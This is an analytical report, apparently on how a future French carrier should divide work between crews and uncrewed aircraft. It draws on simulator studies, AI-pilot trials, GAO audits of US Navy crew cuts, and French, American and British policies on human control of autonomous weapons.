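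Simulators are better for measuring the effect of different divisions of roles. In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The participants either controlled the drones by hand, approved what the software proposed, or let it act unless they objected. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others, and nobody told them which they had. The researchers measured efficiency, workload, awareness, trust and how often people noticed bad advice. Approving each proposal had clear advantages over the other two methods.

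On the ten-level scale of automation, this result favours level 5 over level 6. Twelve people and one kind of task are not enough to settle the choice for a warship, especially one with much better software. The experiment's design is more useful than its result, because a navy could repeat the experiment with its own sailors whenever the software improves.

A wargame can raise a new question about the division of roles without answering the original one. In 2023 the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, ran a wargame about a war with China in which players often sent uncrewed aircraft ahead to disrupt Chinese air defences before the crewed fighters arrived. This suggests commanders may want uncrewed aircraft to work far from the pilot, where communication links are worst. However, the umpires had to assume how well the drones would perform, and players might have kept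 them closer if they had been told the drones were less capable.

People also learn in simulators how far to trust a machine. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be key to building trust between operators and drones. Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December 2026 that he wants crews to make their errors in a virtual world that extends the real one seamlessly, instead of in a separate simulator that often lags behind. But more trust is useful only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it, and a simulated drone that never fails will teach pilots to rely too much on the real one.

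### Flying with software and with stand-ins

American researchers have tested AI agents first in a simulator and then in a real fighter. In a 2020 competition run by DARPA, an agent won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. It had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no sensor provides. DARPA and the Air Force then put agents aboard the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and by the end the aircraft was dogfighting against a crewed F-16. Pilots aboard could switch the agent off but did not need to during the dogfights.

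Saab and Helsing tried a different division of roles in Sweden in 2025. On three flights of a Gripen E, the pilot handed over the flying to an AI agent called Centaur but kept control of the weapon. Centaur manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The third flight was against a real Gripen. The companies could test this arrangement without waiting for a new aircraft because they used a fighter already in service. Three flights cannot show how well a pilot judges the moment to fire after the software has chosen the position, approach and timing.

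The US Air Force's squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is working out how people will use the service's new drones. It started with whatever aircraft it could get. At Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise in 2026, it worked with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing drone first developed for Australia. In *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, D'Urso (2026) reports that the drone flew with a crewed F-15EX and took part in a trial of rearming and refuelling at a temporary base. Ground work also matters for the division of roles, because someone has to rearm and refuel a drone wherever it lands.

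A stand-in can mislead if it differs too much from the aircraft it represents. At Biggin Hill in early 1937, the Westland Wallaces that stood in for bombers were so slow that they hampered the work on intercepting several formations, and Douglas had to ask Bomber Command for something better. The Ghost Bat is at least a modern combat drone, but it is not one of the types the US Air Force has ordered.

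Tests with those types now involve more than the single drone that an F-22 pilot directed in October 2026. At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, point out that the Air Force may learn as much from planning the trip as from the exercise.

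Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that this would be the drones' first live test of a complete chain of actions, alongside older and newer crewed fighters attacking enemy air power. He expected it to be small. He wanted to learn whether the radio and the "target" button worked, but thought what pilots learned about trusting the drones would be just as valuable.

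Such an exercise is good at revealing practical problems, such as a pilot being unable to reach the tablet in a hard turn. It is much less suited to comparing two divisions of roles, because weather, opponents and software change from one flight to the next, and the Air Force can't fly the same mission fifty times with different pilots. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulator, then use a few flights to check whether the better division still works in the air.

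### How many vehicles can one person direct?

Trials can measure neglect time and interaction time, which researchers use in a formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it.

vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a teammate can work alone for 60 seconds, then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. While the first teammate works alone, the operator can deal with four others, so one operator can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 teammates.

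The operator may also lose time on every interaction, for example by trying to remember what the teammate was doing or waiting for a picture to arrive over a slow link. If that adds 15 seconds, the total is 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. A slow link or a confusing display can therefore leave a ship with two fewer teammates per operator, even when the aircraft are just as capable.

The formula makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the vehicles are identical and don't affect one another, that they need attention at evenly spaced moments and for a fixed time, and that the operator has nothing else to do. In practice several vehicles will need help at once, probably when the enemy appears. Even in quiet conditions, their requests are unlikely to be evenly spaced. If the 60 and 15 seconds are averages and the times vary at random, each of five vehicles waits about 19 seconds on average for the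 operator. With three vehicles, the wait falls to about 7 seconds.

A pilot also has to fly the fighter. If that takes half the pilot's time, the limit of five falls to two and a half, so the pilot can direct two teammates. With the extra 15 seconds, the limit is one and a half, so the pilot can direct only one. This would be a serious restriction for the single-seat naval Rafale.

The formula also helps to judge ambitious plans. Trevithick reports that proposals for the American drones have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. With 15 seconds of interaction and 15 seconds of lost time for each drone, eight drones would each have to work alone for 210 seconds, even if the pilot did nothing else. At 900 kilometres an hour, a drone covers more than 50 kilometres in that time. Such drones would mostly carry out a plan on their own, with occasional corrections.

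When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of drone control in 2008, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. The largest delays occurred when operators lost track of the situation and did not realise that a drone needed help. Better automation does not necessarily prevent these delays, because an operator who deals with each drone less often has more to catch up on.

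RAND's crews spent less time on each aircraft with practice, which suggests a correction in the other direction. Planners should measure both times repeatedly during training and use the values from a normally trained crew. Even then, the formula covers only the time spent directing vehicles. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that the US Army is finding a limit to how many uncrewed systems a unit can handle. Soldiers also have to carry, charge and repair their drones, and on a carrier the same kind of work takes up mechanics, workshops and berths.

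### Putting the errors back

The main weakness of all these trials is that the imagined machine behaves as its designers expect. Chapman accepted in 1957 that people can simulate something only as far as they understand it. He was confident about modelling an aircraft's flight and its detection by radar, because the geometry was well known. Today it is similarly easy to simulate a drone's flight path, but not the mistakes the drone would make.

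Suppose the designers expect software to mistake lorries for missile launchers occasionally and at random. In their simulator, an operator learns to check a doubtful report from one machine teammate by asking another to look. The real software might mistake nearly every snow-covered lorry for a launcher. All three teammates run the same program, so they would all make the same mistake, and the operator's check would make it look more convincing.

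Testers can make up for some of this by deliberately adding faults, as Ruff and his colleagues did when they made the software's advice wrong 5% of the time. Someone other than the designers should choose the faults, and the operators should not know what to expect. The faults should include some that affect every machine at once, some that grow gradually, and some in which the machine reports high confidence that nothing is wrong.

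The rate of faults is harder to set. At the earlier rate of two images a minute each, three teammates produce 360 an hour. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 images, testers will need about 28 hours to see ten mistakes. Making it wrong once in 20 saves time by producing 18 mistakes an hour. However, an operator who catches a mistake every few minutes stays more alert than one who has seen none all morning. A sensible compromise is to use the high rate to find out which mistakes operators can recognise, then run a few long sessions with a single fault near the end.

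Tests should also include faults in the communication links. Foreign broadcasting stations interfered with the Royal Air Force's radio during its exercises in 1937, and Campbell records a proposal to have the Post Office or the Admiralty jam it in an organised way. A modern test could use a separate team to cut or delay the link at times the team chooses. If the team can also watch how the operators respond and adapt its attacks, the test avoids the fixed attacks of RAND's laboratory.

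Since nobody knows how good the future software will be, each trial should also vary the machine's ability. With 15 seconds of interaction and 15 of lost time, an operator can handle at most two machines that can work alone for 30 seconds, three that can manage 60 seconds, or five that can manage 120. The number of berths should not be based on a crew that copes only with the best machine. The best machine still needs testing, because it may leave operators with so little to do that they stop paying attention.

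Real components can gradually replace the imagined ones. A navy could already put a current image-recognition program into its simulator instead of a hidden person. The program would make real mistakes, including some its designers had not expected, although the software installed in 2038 would make different ones. Each time the navy changed the program, it could give the same recorded images to a new group of operators and see whether they needed different information on their screens. If they did, finding out would be much cheaper while the consoles were still plywood mock-ups.

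## Did earlier programmes succeed when they settled crews and roles in advance?

The US Navy did not learn how many people several of its new ships needed until it had built them, when a mistake costs far more than it does in a plywood mock-up. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed three of these ship classes for about two decades. Britain's National Audit Office examined an attempt to change the flight deck of the Queen Elizabeth-class carriers. The figures in the table come from their reports.

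| Programme | Assumption | When the assumption dates from | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littoral Combat Ship | 40 sailors can run the ship, and its mission equipment is exchangeable | 2005 | About 70 sailors, with each crew trained for one mission | $478 million a ship instead of $220 million |
| Zumwalt destroyer | 95 to 150 sailors | 1997 | A looser goal of 125 to 175, and larger crews than planned | Running costs of three ships up from $6.8 billion to $10.4 billion |
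| Ford-class carrier | 4,476 people, including aircrew | Start of the programme | 4,656 to 4,758 people | Running costs of four ships up from $77 billion to $123 billion |
| Queen Elizabeth-class carrier | One ship can have catapults for £800 million | 2010 | The estimate reached £2 billion, and Britain gave up in 2012 | £74 million written off |

Crew numbers account for only part of the last column. The price of the first two littoral ships, for example, had more than doubled by 2007, years before the Navy added sailors.

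### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for shallow coastal water. The Navy wanted to fit each ship with a package of equipment for hunting submarines, clearing mines or fighting other vessels, and to swap the package when the mission changed. Each package would come with its own team. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010) gives the planned total as 78 people: 40 to run the ship, typically 15 for the package and 23 for the aircraft.

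By 2005, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, the Navy had a detailed concept of operations, but technologies for the mission packages were still immature. That year the Pentagon's testing office advised the Navy, in *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, to pay particular attention to crew size. The office also reported that the Navy now wanted 13 ships in the first batch instead of four. The increase would turn what could have been an experiment into a small fleet.

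GAO found that by 2013 the Navy had almost half of the planned ships under contract, although it would not be able to show that the packages met their minimum requirements until it finished tests planned for 2019. It had also raised the core crew from 40 to 50. That same year it sent USS Freedom to Singapore to "prove its concept", according to GAO's *Deployment of USS Freedom Revealed Risks in Implementing Operational Concepts*. The ten-month deployment produced useful data on running and supporting the ship, but the Navy learned little about swapping packages because Freedom carried only the one for fighting other vessels.

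The Navy changed the concept for the Littoral Combat Ship in 2016, after engine trouble ended one ship's deployment and stopped another from reaching its home port. It merged the two teams on each ship into one crew of about 70, which trains for a single mission, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022). The Navy can still change a ship's mission, but must now change the crew as well as the equipment.

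Every absence was a problem on the Littoral Combat Ship, because the crew was so small and each person had several jobs that few others could do. An engineman also had to know how to manage hazardous materials, and a gunner's mate might also coordinate maintenance, so the Navy struggled to find replacements with the right combination of skills. The crew that Australian analysts designed for an early-warning aircraft was flexible in a more useful way, because several people could do each job.

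The Navy had also moved most maintenance from the crew to contractors, but sailors still had to accompany them for security and safety. When the Navy decided to give much of this work back to its own people, it lacked some of the technical data they would need. In 2022 GAO reported that the ships had still not demonstrated the capabilities their missions required, and that tests had found problems with their ability to defend themselves.

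### The Zumwalt and the Ford

The Navy was much more ambitious with the Zumwalt destroyer. The previous class needed 365 sailors. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), the Navy set a goal of 95 to 150 in 1997 and made it one of the few requirements that could get the programme cancelled if missed. Acting early made sense because, by the Navy's own analysis, early decisions fix about 85% of a ship's lifetime cost before the programme has spent 10% of it, and the crew is the largest single expense.

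The designers planned an automated bridge, offices ashore to handle some of the paperwork, and rooms without corners, which are easier to clean. They also relied on immature technology for controlling damage and running the ship's computers. In November 2001 the Navy restructured the programme and relaxed the goal for crew size to between 125 and 175.

GAO calculated that a crew of 150 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, or more than $18 billion for the 32 ships then planned, but the Navy bought only three. GAO's 2020 report *Navy Shipbuilding* listed larger crews as a major reason the ships' running costs had grown. The Navy had also expected a contractor to maintain the ships, then took over the work and found their unusual equipment hard to support. The mission changed too, from attacking targets on land to "offensive surface strike", according to GAO's 2018 *Navy Shipbuilding*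 report.

The $600 million works out at about $80,000 a year for each sailor removed. On the Littoral Combat Ship, maintenance has cost $21 million a year per ship instead of the expected $7.1 million. Even after allowing for inflation, the difference would pay for more than 100 sailors, more than the ship's whole crew. Extra sailors would not have prevented all of those repairs, but the Navy was risking a large increase in maintenance costs for a much smaller saving on crew.

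The Ford-class carrier had a more modest goal and came closer to it. The previous class carried 5,200 people. The Navy first planned for 4,476 on the Ford, but was already adding to that number before the ship's first deployment. On the December 2019 figures, the Navy has kept 61% to 75% of the planned reduction. These figures are for a ship with every post filled. The Navy usually fills about 95% of posts, so GAO estimated it would need at least 200 more sailors to make up for the gaps.

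The Ford has kept a smaller share of its planned cost saving. The Navy expected average running costs to fall from $490 million a year to $278 million, but now expects them to fall to $391 million, 47% of the planned reduction. A change in accounting may explain up to a fifth of the growth in running costs across the ship classes that GAO examined. The first ship was also expensive to build, at an estimated $12.9 billion in 2017, after cost growth that GAO put at nearly 23%.

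GAO found that the Navy had put sailors back on its new ships partly because the automation was less reliable than planned. On one amphibious ship, software meant to reduce the crew controlled 92% of the systems. In 2009, inspectors found so many false alarms that they expected sailors to learn to ignore them. They concluded that the ship would need more people to monitor its systems, the kind of job that Fitts had warned about in 1951. The Navy accepted the ship anyway, and has since spent over $90 million repairing the control system on three ships.

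The Navy's cost estimators told GAO that they treated the crew figures as fixed requirements, so they never tested a larger crew in their calculations. Dewar's planning method is meant to find assumptions like this one, which a plan depends on.

In its 2003 report, GAO recommended that other programmes set crew goals early, as the Zumwalt programme had. In its 2020 report, it criticised the Navy for basing cost estimates on such goals. Both positions make sense, because a demanding goal makes designers look for work to remove but is a poor forecast of how much they will find. A navy that aims for a crew of 150 can still build berths for 200 in case it misses the goal.

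### Work that the planners missed

The Navy also cut crews on its existing ships, under an initiative called "optimal manning" that began in 2001. By 2010 it had decided the cuts were harming readiness, and it started to reverse them. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that personnel spending fell for most ship classes, but higher maintenance costs cancelled out the saving.

It is unclear how much smaller crews contributed to the rise in maintenance costs. Navy officials blamed longer deployments as well as smaller crews, and GAO did not separate the two effects. Costs also kept rising for most ship classes after the crew-reduction initiative ended and the Navy had restored some of the sailors.

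GAO's finding about how the Navy calculated crew sizes is more useful to planners. The Navy used a standard working week that probably overstated sailors' productive time, and it did not measure their work in port. After it corrected these figures, the required crew of its existing destroyers rose by 32, or about 10%, mostly because it had counted the work properly. A navy that used the old method for a future ship would therefore start with too few people even if all the new technology worked.

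Ships may also sail without their full crews. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) reports that the Navy has historically assigned fewer people to ships than safe operation requires, and that such shortages contributed to fatal collisions in 2017. A division of roles that works only when every post is filled will often fail.

### A flight deck that was expensive to change

Britain's two new carriers each have a crew of about 700 without their aircraft embarked, roughly as many as the much smaller carriers they replaced. Automated equipment like that in a large warehouse moves bombs and missiles up from the magazines. Designers could decide to automate this task early with some confidence, because they knew the size and weight of the weapons and the equipment did not have to recognise or judge anything.

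The flight deck caused much more trouble, although the design was supposed to be adaptable. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered the ships with a ramp, for the version of the American F-35 that can take off from a short deck and land vertically. In October 2010 the government switched to a longer-range version that needs catapults and arresting gear. According to the National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2011), this change raised the estimated cost of the carriers from £5.24 billion to £6.24 billion and meant that Britain would operate one ship for 150 to 200 days a year instead of always having a carrier available.

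The National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2013) attributes the failure of the change to rising cost and delay. By February 2012 the estimate for the conversion had risen from £800 million to about £2 billion. The ministry put the cost of both carriers at £5.46 billion at the time, so converting one would have cost nearly three quarters as much as building it. The aircraft and catapults would also have been ready in 2023 instead of 2020, a delay the head of the armed forces considered unacceptable. In May 2012 the government returned to the ramp design.

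The auditors traced the mistake to immature data and flawed assumptions in 2010, partly because the ministry had excluded its industrial partners from the discussion. An adaptable deck is a real option in the financial sense, but the ministry decided to convert the deck before finding out how much the conversion would cost. The original design should include a shipyard's estimate for later conversion, which should be updated as work on the ship progresses.

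By stopping early, the ministry avoided spending £123 million on further studies and ordering about £500 million of equipment that takes a long time to make. It estimated that the ramp would be £1.2 billion cheaper over ten years, but only £600 million cheaper over thirty, because the aircraft that use it cost more. Those aircraft also have a shorter range and carry less. Britain's carriers would also struggle to launch the kind of heavy combat drone that France is looking for.

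### Carriers before their aircraft were ready

American carrier aviation between the world wars is a common example of a navy working out a concept while the machines were still immature. In the early 1920s, naval aircraft were slow biplanes with small bombs. Kaushal and colleagues recount that supporters persuaded the battleship admirals to accept carriers by promising that aircraft would act as spotters for the battleships. This modest role got carriers to sea without a fight over which side mattered more.

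Officers explored bigger roles for aircraft in games at the Naval War College, using rules and umpires instead of real aircraft. One lesson was that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once. Joseph Reeves, who came from the college to command the fleet's aircraft in 1925, applied this aboard the Langley, a converted coal ship. By changing how the crew parked, launched and recovered aircraft, he raised the number aboard from about a dozen to around forty. The aircraft had barely improved, and the gain came from reorganising how people worked, as it did at Biggin Hill a decade later.

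In a fleet exercise in January 1929, the carrier Saratoga left the battleships behind and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal, which the umpires judged a success. The Navy, which then had three carriers, had committed to flat decks, hangars and a few large hulls but not to one job for the aircraft, so it could revise their role after each exercise. For the Littoral Combat Ship, by contrast, the Navy planned the equipment in detail and had dozens of hulls on order before the equipment worked.

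Games and exercises could also give misleading results, because the umpires had to guess how much damage an air attack would do. They also do not guarantee success. Britain had carriers before the United States and exercised with them too, yet its naval aviation had fallen behind by 1939.

### Should the concept come first?

Kaushal and colleagues argue that senior leaders should set out a vision of future warfare and fit human-machine teaming into it, so that it is "not left to random experimentation at the fringes". They admire Admiral John Fisher, who scrapped many of the Royal Navy's older battleships in the early twentieth century to make way for dreadnoughts. Corman and Lavernhe also want doctrine to come before technology. The argument has some force because officers who run today's equipment seldom volunteer to give up its budget, and small trials rarely give them a reason to.

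But Fisher's dreadnought was a faster battleship with more heavy guns, and engineers already knew how to make the guns and the turbines. The planners of the Littoral Combat Ship had a clear vision too, but it required equipment that nobody had finished developing. So planners can safely buy ships to fit a concept once the main parts exist. Until then, they should use the concept only to guide experiments.

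Kaushal and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend gradual change where the implications of a technology are unclear. They cite the aircraft carrier, whose importance became clear only about 20 years after the first tests of aircraft at sea. They want planners to decide whether a programme needs sudden or gradual change before choosing how to run it. This is sensible advice, although planners may not know which kind of change a programme needs until quite late.

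The war in Ukraine is the main evidence for letting users work out the concept of operation. In 2022 soldiers and volunteers began attaching explosives to small racing drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles could fly into a vehicle. When jamming broke the radio link, engineers on both sides tried new frequencies, then software that steers the drone automatically over the last stretch, and later drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Crews changed too, and a pilot now often works with a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives and repairs the aircraft. No defence ministry had planned this division of roles before the war.

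Ukraine did start with some concept, however. Its soldiers knew they needed to stop armoured vehicles while short of artillery shells, and they looked for a machine that could do it. They also learned quickly because the enemy showed them every day what did not work, often by killing people. A navy at peace gets no such feedback and has to pay for exercises that imitate it.

### Are ships and small drones comparable?

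The Navy started the Littoral Combat Ship programme in 2004 and made its first major revision to the ships' crews 12 years later. At the front-line pace of one software version every 12 weeks, a drone team would have gone through 52 versions in that time. A bad version wastes little money when a small drone costs a few hundred dollars, but each Littoral Combat Ship cost $478 million, and the Navy could not scrap the first 20 and start again.

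How easily a machine can be adapted to a new role seems to depend more on its size and whether it carries a crew than on whether it goes to sea. Ukraine's uncrewed boats began in 2022 as fast hulls full of explosives that rammed ships in harbour. By the end of 2024, Ukraine was also using them to fire missiles at helicopters. The boats are only a few metres long and need no berths, so their builders could change their layout between attacks.

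A carrier's drones and software could change at closer to this pace, but its hull and berths cannot. Navies can still test a new hull by buying a few ships and waiting before ordering more. The US Navy gave up that chance when it raised the first batch from four ships to 13. France is building only one carrier, so it has no first batch to learn from. It could instead use the Charles de Gaulle, which will remain in service until 2038, to experiment with combat drones, as the US Navy used the Langley to experiment with aircraft. But the Charles de Gaulle is much more valuable than the Langley, an old coal carrier, so the French navy will be less willing to use it for experiments that might fail.

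### Cases that attract attention

These cases do not show how often early decisions fail. Congress is more likely to order an audit of a programme in trouble than of one going well. Historians study interwar carriers because the Pacific war made them famous, and most of the drone designs that failed in Ukraine left few records.

Successful crew plans attract much less attention. In 2003, GAO mentioned in a single sentence that the British Type 23 and Dutch M-class frigates had crews 30% to 40% smaller than the previous generation. Their designers had analysed each task to decide whether a person or a machine should do it, as the Zumwalt programme did. The Zumwalt programme aimed for a cut of 60% to 70%, so the size of the cut may have mattered more than the method. There are too few ships to prove this, but the Ford, which had a modest goal, fits the pattern.

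The T-AKE, an American supply ship, shows that a navy can also reduce a crew without much new machinery. GAO reported a planned crew of 172, about 60% smaller than the naval crews of older supply ships. Most of the reduction came from using civilian mariners, who had more experience, kept fewer people on watch and organised maintenance differently. The older ships needed 182 to 215 people with civilian crews, so the new design reduced the crew by only another 5% to 20%. A destroyer could not copy all of this, because it has to keep fighting after a missile hit and a supply ship does not.

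France Libre's planners can use the American figures as a rough check on their own total of 2,000 people. If the total grew by 4% to 6%, as the Ford's did, the ship would need about 80 to 125 more places, which would take up around half of the 200 that the navy has set aside for reinforcements. The Littoral Combat Ship's crew, excluding aircrew, grew by 27%, from 55 to about 70. The same growth on France Libre would mean about 545 more people, and the ship has no room for them. A large carrier is probably more like the Ford, but even then the navy may want the reinforcement places for specialists, such as the data scientists it has begun sending to sea.

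## Which decisions must stay with people whatever the technology?

Some jobs aboard France Libre will remain however good the software becomes, because law or French policy reserves them for people. The laws of war place duties on the people who plan an attack, whatever equipment they use. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm.

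However, the treaties do not specify when a person must make each judgement. A commander who approves a shot ten seconds before launch and one who approves a patrol area an hour before may both be acting lawfully. Planners can therefore be sure somebody will have to judge each attack and answer for it, but they need national policy for anything more specific.

### The French distinction

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction that French policy uses in *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021). It separates two kinds of weapon, known by their French initials:

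- A **SALA**, or fully autonomous lethal weapon, can change its own operating rules beyond the limits people first set, and can work out an action without any commander having assessed the situation.
- A **SALIA**, or lethal weapon with some autonomy, can identify and even attack targets, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks for a limited area and time. Technical safeguards must keep it within these limits.

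The committee endorsed the government's refusal to use SALA and also opposed making or exporting them. It argued that these weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must freely control its armed forces, offer no assurance of respecting the laws of war, and violate French military ethics. Only the argument about the laws of war depends on how well the machine performs. The other objections would still apply to software that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. Planners can therefore expect the refusal to last, although the committee wants to update its opinion periodically.

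For SALIA, the committee reserves several decisions for the chain of command:

- setting the objective, area, time limit, constraints and rules of engagement for each mission
- changing the objective or cancelling the mission
- approving new limits, however urgent the situation
- approving any order from one machine to another that goes beyond the original limits
- assessing the results of lethal action afterwards.

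Suppose three armed uncrewed aircraft are searching a coast for missile launchers. They are allowed to divide the area among themselves, but if one detects a launcher just outside the boundary, it must request permission before attacking. The link between aircraft and ship therefore needs messages for setting limits, requesting changes to them and refusing those requests. Engineers can define these messages before anyone chooses the algorithm.

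The committee also wants risk analysis to begin with the first statement of military need, and checks throughout the weapon's life. Officials should write the decisions reserved for people into that statement and the later specification, because the French procurement instruction has no separate step for dividing work between crew and machine.

In January 2025 the committee published a broader *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* by the French armed forces. It recommends that commanders be able to adjust the level of automation of some functions to suit the circumstances, and that personnel keep the skills to fight without AI. The committee also wants clear responsibilities for commanders, manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data.

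The 2021 opinion does not cover software that only helps people decide. The French navy's SIGNAL strategy includes such software, which would recommend targets to commanders. A bad recommendation could lead to an unlawful attack even though the software never fires a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to attack as a weapon system. This would cover decision-support software, but could also subject much of the combat cloud to weapons rules.

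In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes* (June 2026), the French deputy Pierre Pribetich calls the distinction excessively formal and easy to get round. He argues that states could build weapons just on the permitted side of the line and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly in a war.

Pribetich also describes SALIA as leaving the final decision to attack with a human. The committee's definition is looser, because it lets a commander assign the attack itself to the machine within set limits. This difference matters to a ship's designers because the carrier needs people and links for every attack on Pribetich's reading, but on the committee's it may need them only when commanders set or change the limits.

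### One drone under three policies

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search an area of 20 by 10 kilometres for 40 minutes. It may attack any air-defence launcher it finds without asking again, but it cannot change the area, the time or the type of target. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means, and the three countries would treat this drone differently.

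| Country | How its policy would probably classify the drone | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| France | SALIA, if technical safeguards enforce the limits | Assess the situation, set the limits and approve any change |
| United States | Autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials review it before development and again before use, unless it is exempt or they waive the review |
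| Britain | No fixed category | Stay involved in a way that suits the circumstances |

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It does not require a human in the loop, but it does require training in the weapon's limits under realistic conditions and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. An uncrewed aircraft that counts as semi-autonomous must not choose new targets when its link fails.

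It is unclear how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Around the time of the 2023 update, Breaking Defense reported that no system had been required to undergo the review, either because none qualified or because officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

The policy is also likely to change more often than the ship. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one aim of the order is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons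 and Reed (2026), would write requirements for review and verification into law. Over a ship's 40 years of service, the Pentagon would review the directive 40 times, so the ship's designers should treat the details of the 2023 version as provisional.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" during their life. That involvement need not come at the moment of firing. The ministry's example is a ship that may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. Its 2024 rules for AI projects, JSP 936, require teams to assess ethical risks and make named people accountable. This approach suits future technology because it avoids a fixed definition of human involvement, but it gives a shipbuilder little help in deciding how many operators to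 accommodate.

### No treaty before 2028 at the earliest

A treaty could narrow these differences. States are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of experts will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

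Most of the parties wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Partway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

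Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became weaker during the last night. The supporters gave up a "protocol", which would have been binding, for an "instrument". By 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, still called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later its president, Spoljaric (2026), argued to the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

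In France, Pribetich's report supported a resolution calling for a binding treaty and a common European position. The National Assembly's European affairs committee adopted its own version. Such resolutions do not bind the government, but they show that a future government might accept stricter rules than the present one.

Work on the carrier's hull will start at Saint-Nazaire in 2031. Even if the experts finish on time and states agree on a treaty, France would still have to ratify it, and the hull may already be under construction by then. Planners can reduce the risk of a ship unsuited to the new rules by designing for strict ones. Without room for people to approve every attack, the ship might have to leave its armed drones ashore if the rules are strict. If they turn out to be loose, a ship with that room could still operate with some of its consoles empty.

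### Ethics in SCAF's design

In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, started a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in SCAF. Engineers discussed the system with officials, academics and people from think tanks and churches, years before anyone could write its final specification.

The forum's working group borrowed a checklist that a European Union expert group had written mainly for civilian AI. The checklist has questions under seven headings, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. The working group listed likely uses of AI in SCAF and applied the questions to one with obvious moral weight, the detection and identification of targets. It found the checklist a useful start, although a weapon needs extra questions. One is what happens when somebody deliberately deceives the camera, which civilian developers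 rarely have to ask.

The forum also produced an "Ethical AI Demonstrator". In its scenario, uncrewed teammates use cameras to look for enemy air defences, software marks the vehicles it recognises, and a human operator checks the identification using the evidence on the screen. The participants could discuss a particular display instead of a principle. An engineer who hears that oversight must be "meaningful" may agree and change nothing, but an engineer who hears that the operator can't tell how old an image is can add the time it was taken.

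The demonstrator is much better evidence that engineers can build such a display than that it improves operators' decisions. Showing an improvement would require comparing operators who have the display with operators who don't, with enough mistakes in the software's advice to reveal a difference. The German forum could not commit France or Spain to its conclusions, but its method does not depend on the joint fighter, and France could use it for the Rafale's combat drone.

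### Turning human control into design features

Engineers cannot test "human control" until somebody breaks it down into features. The table does this, with invented figures, for an armed machine teammate that needs a person's approval for each attack.

| Feature | Possible requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | At least 20 seconds between seeing the evidence and the last moment at which a refusal stops the attack | Use slow links and several contacts at once |
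| Information | The latest image, its age, the doubt about the identity, and any civilians seen nearby | Include cases in which each item is a reason to refuse |
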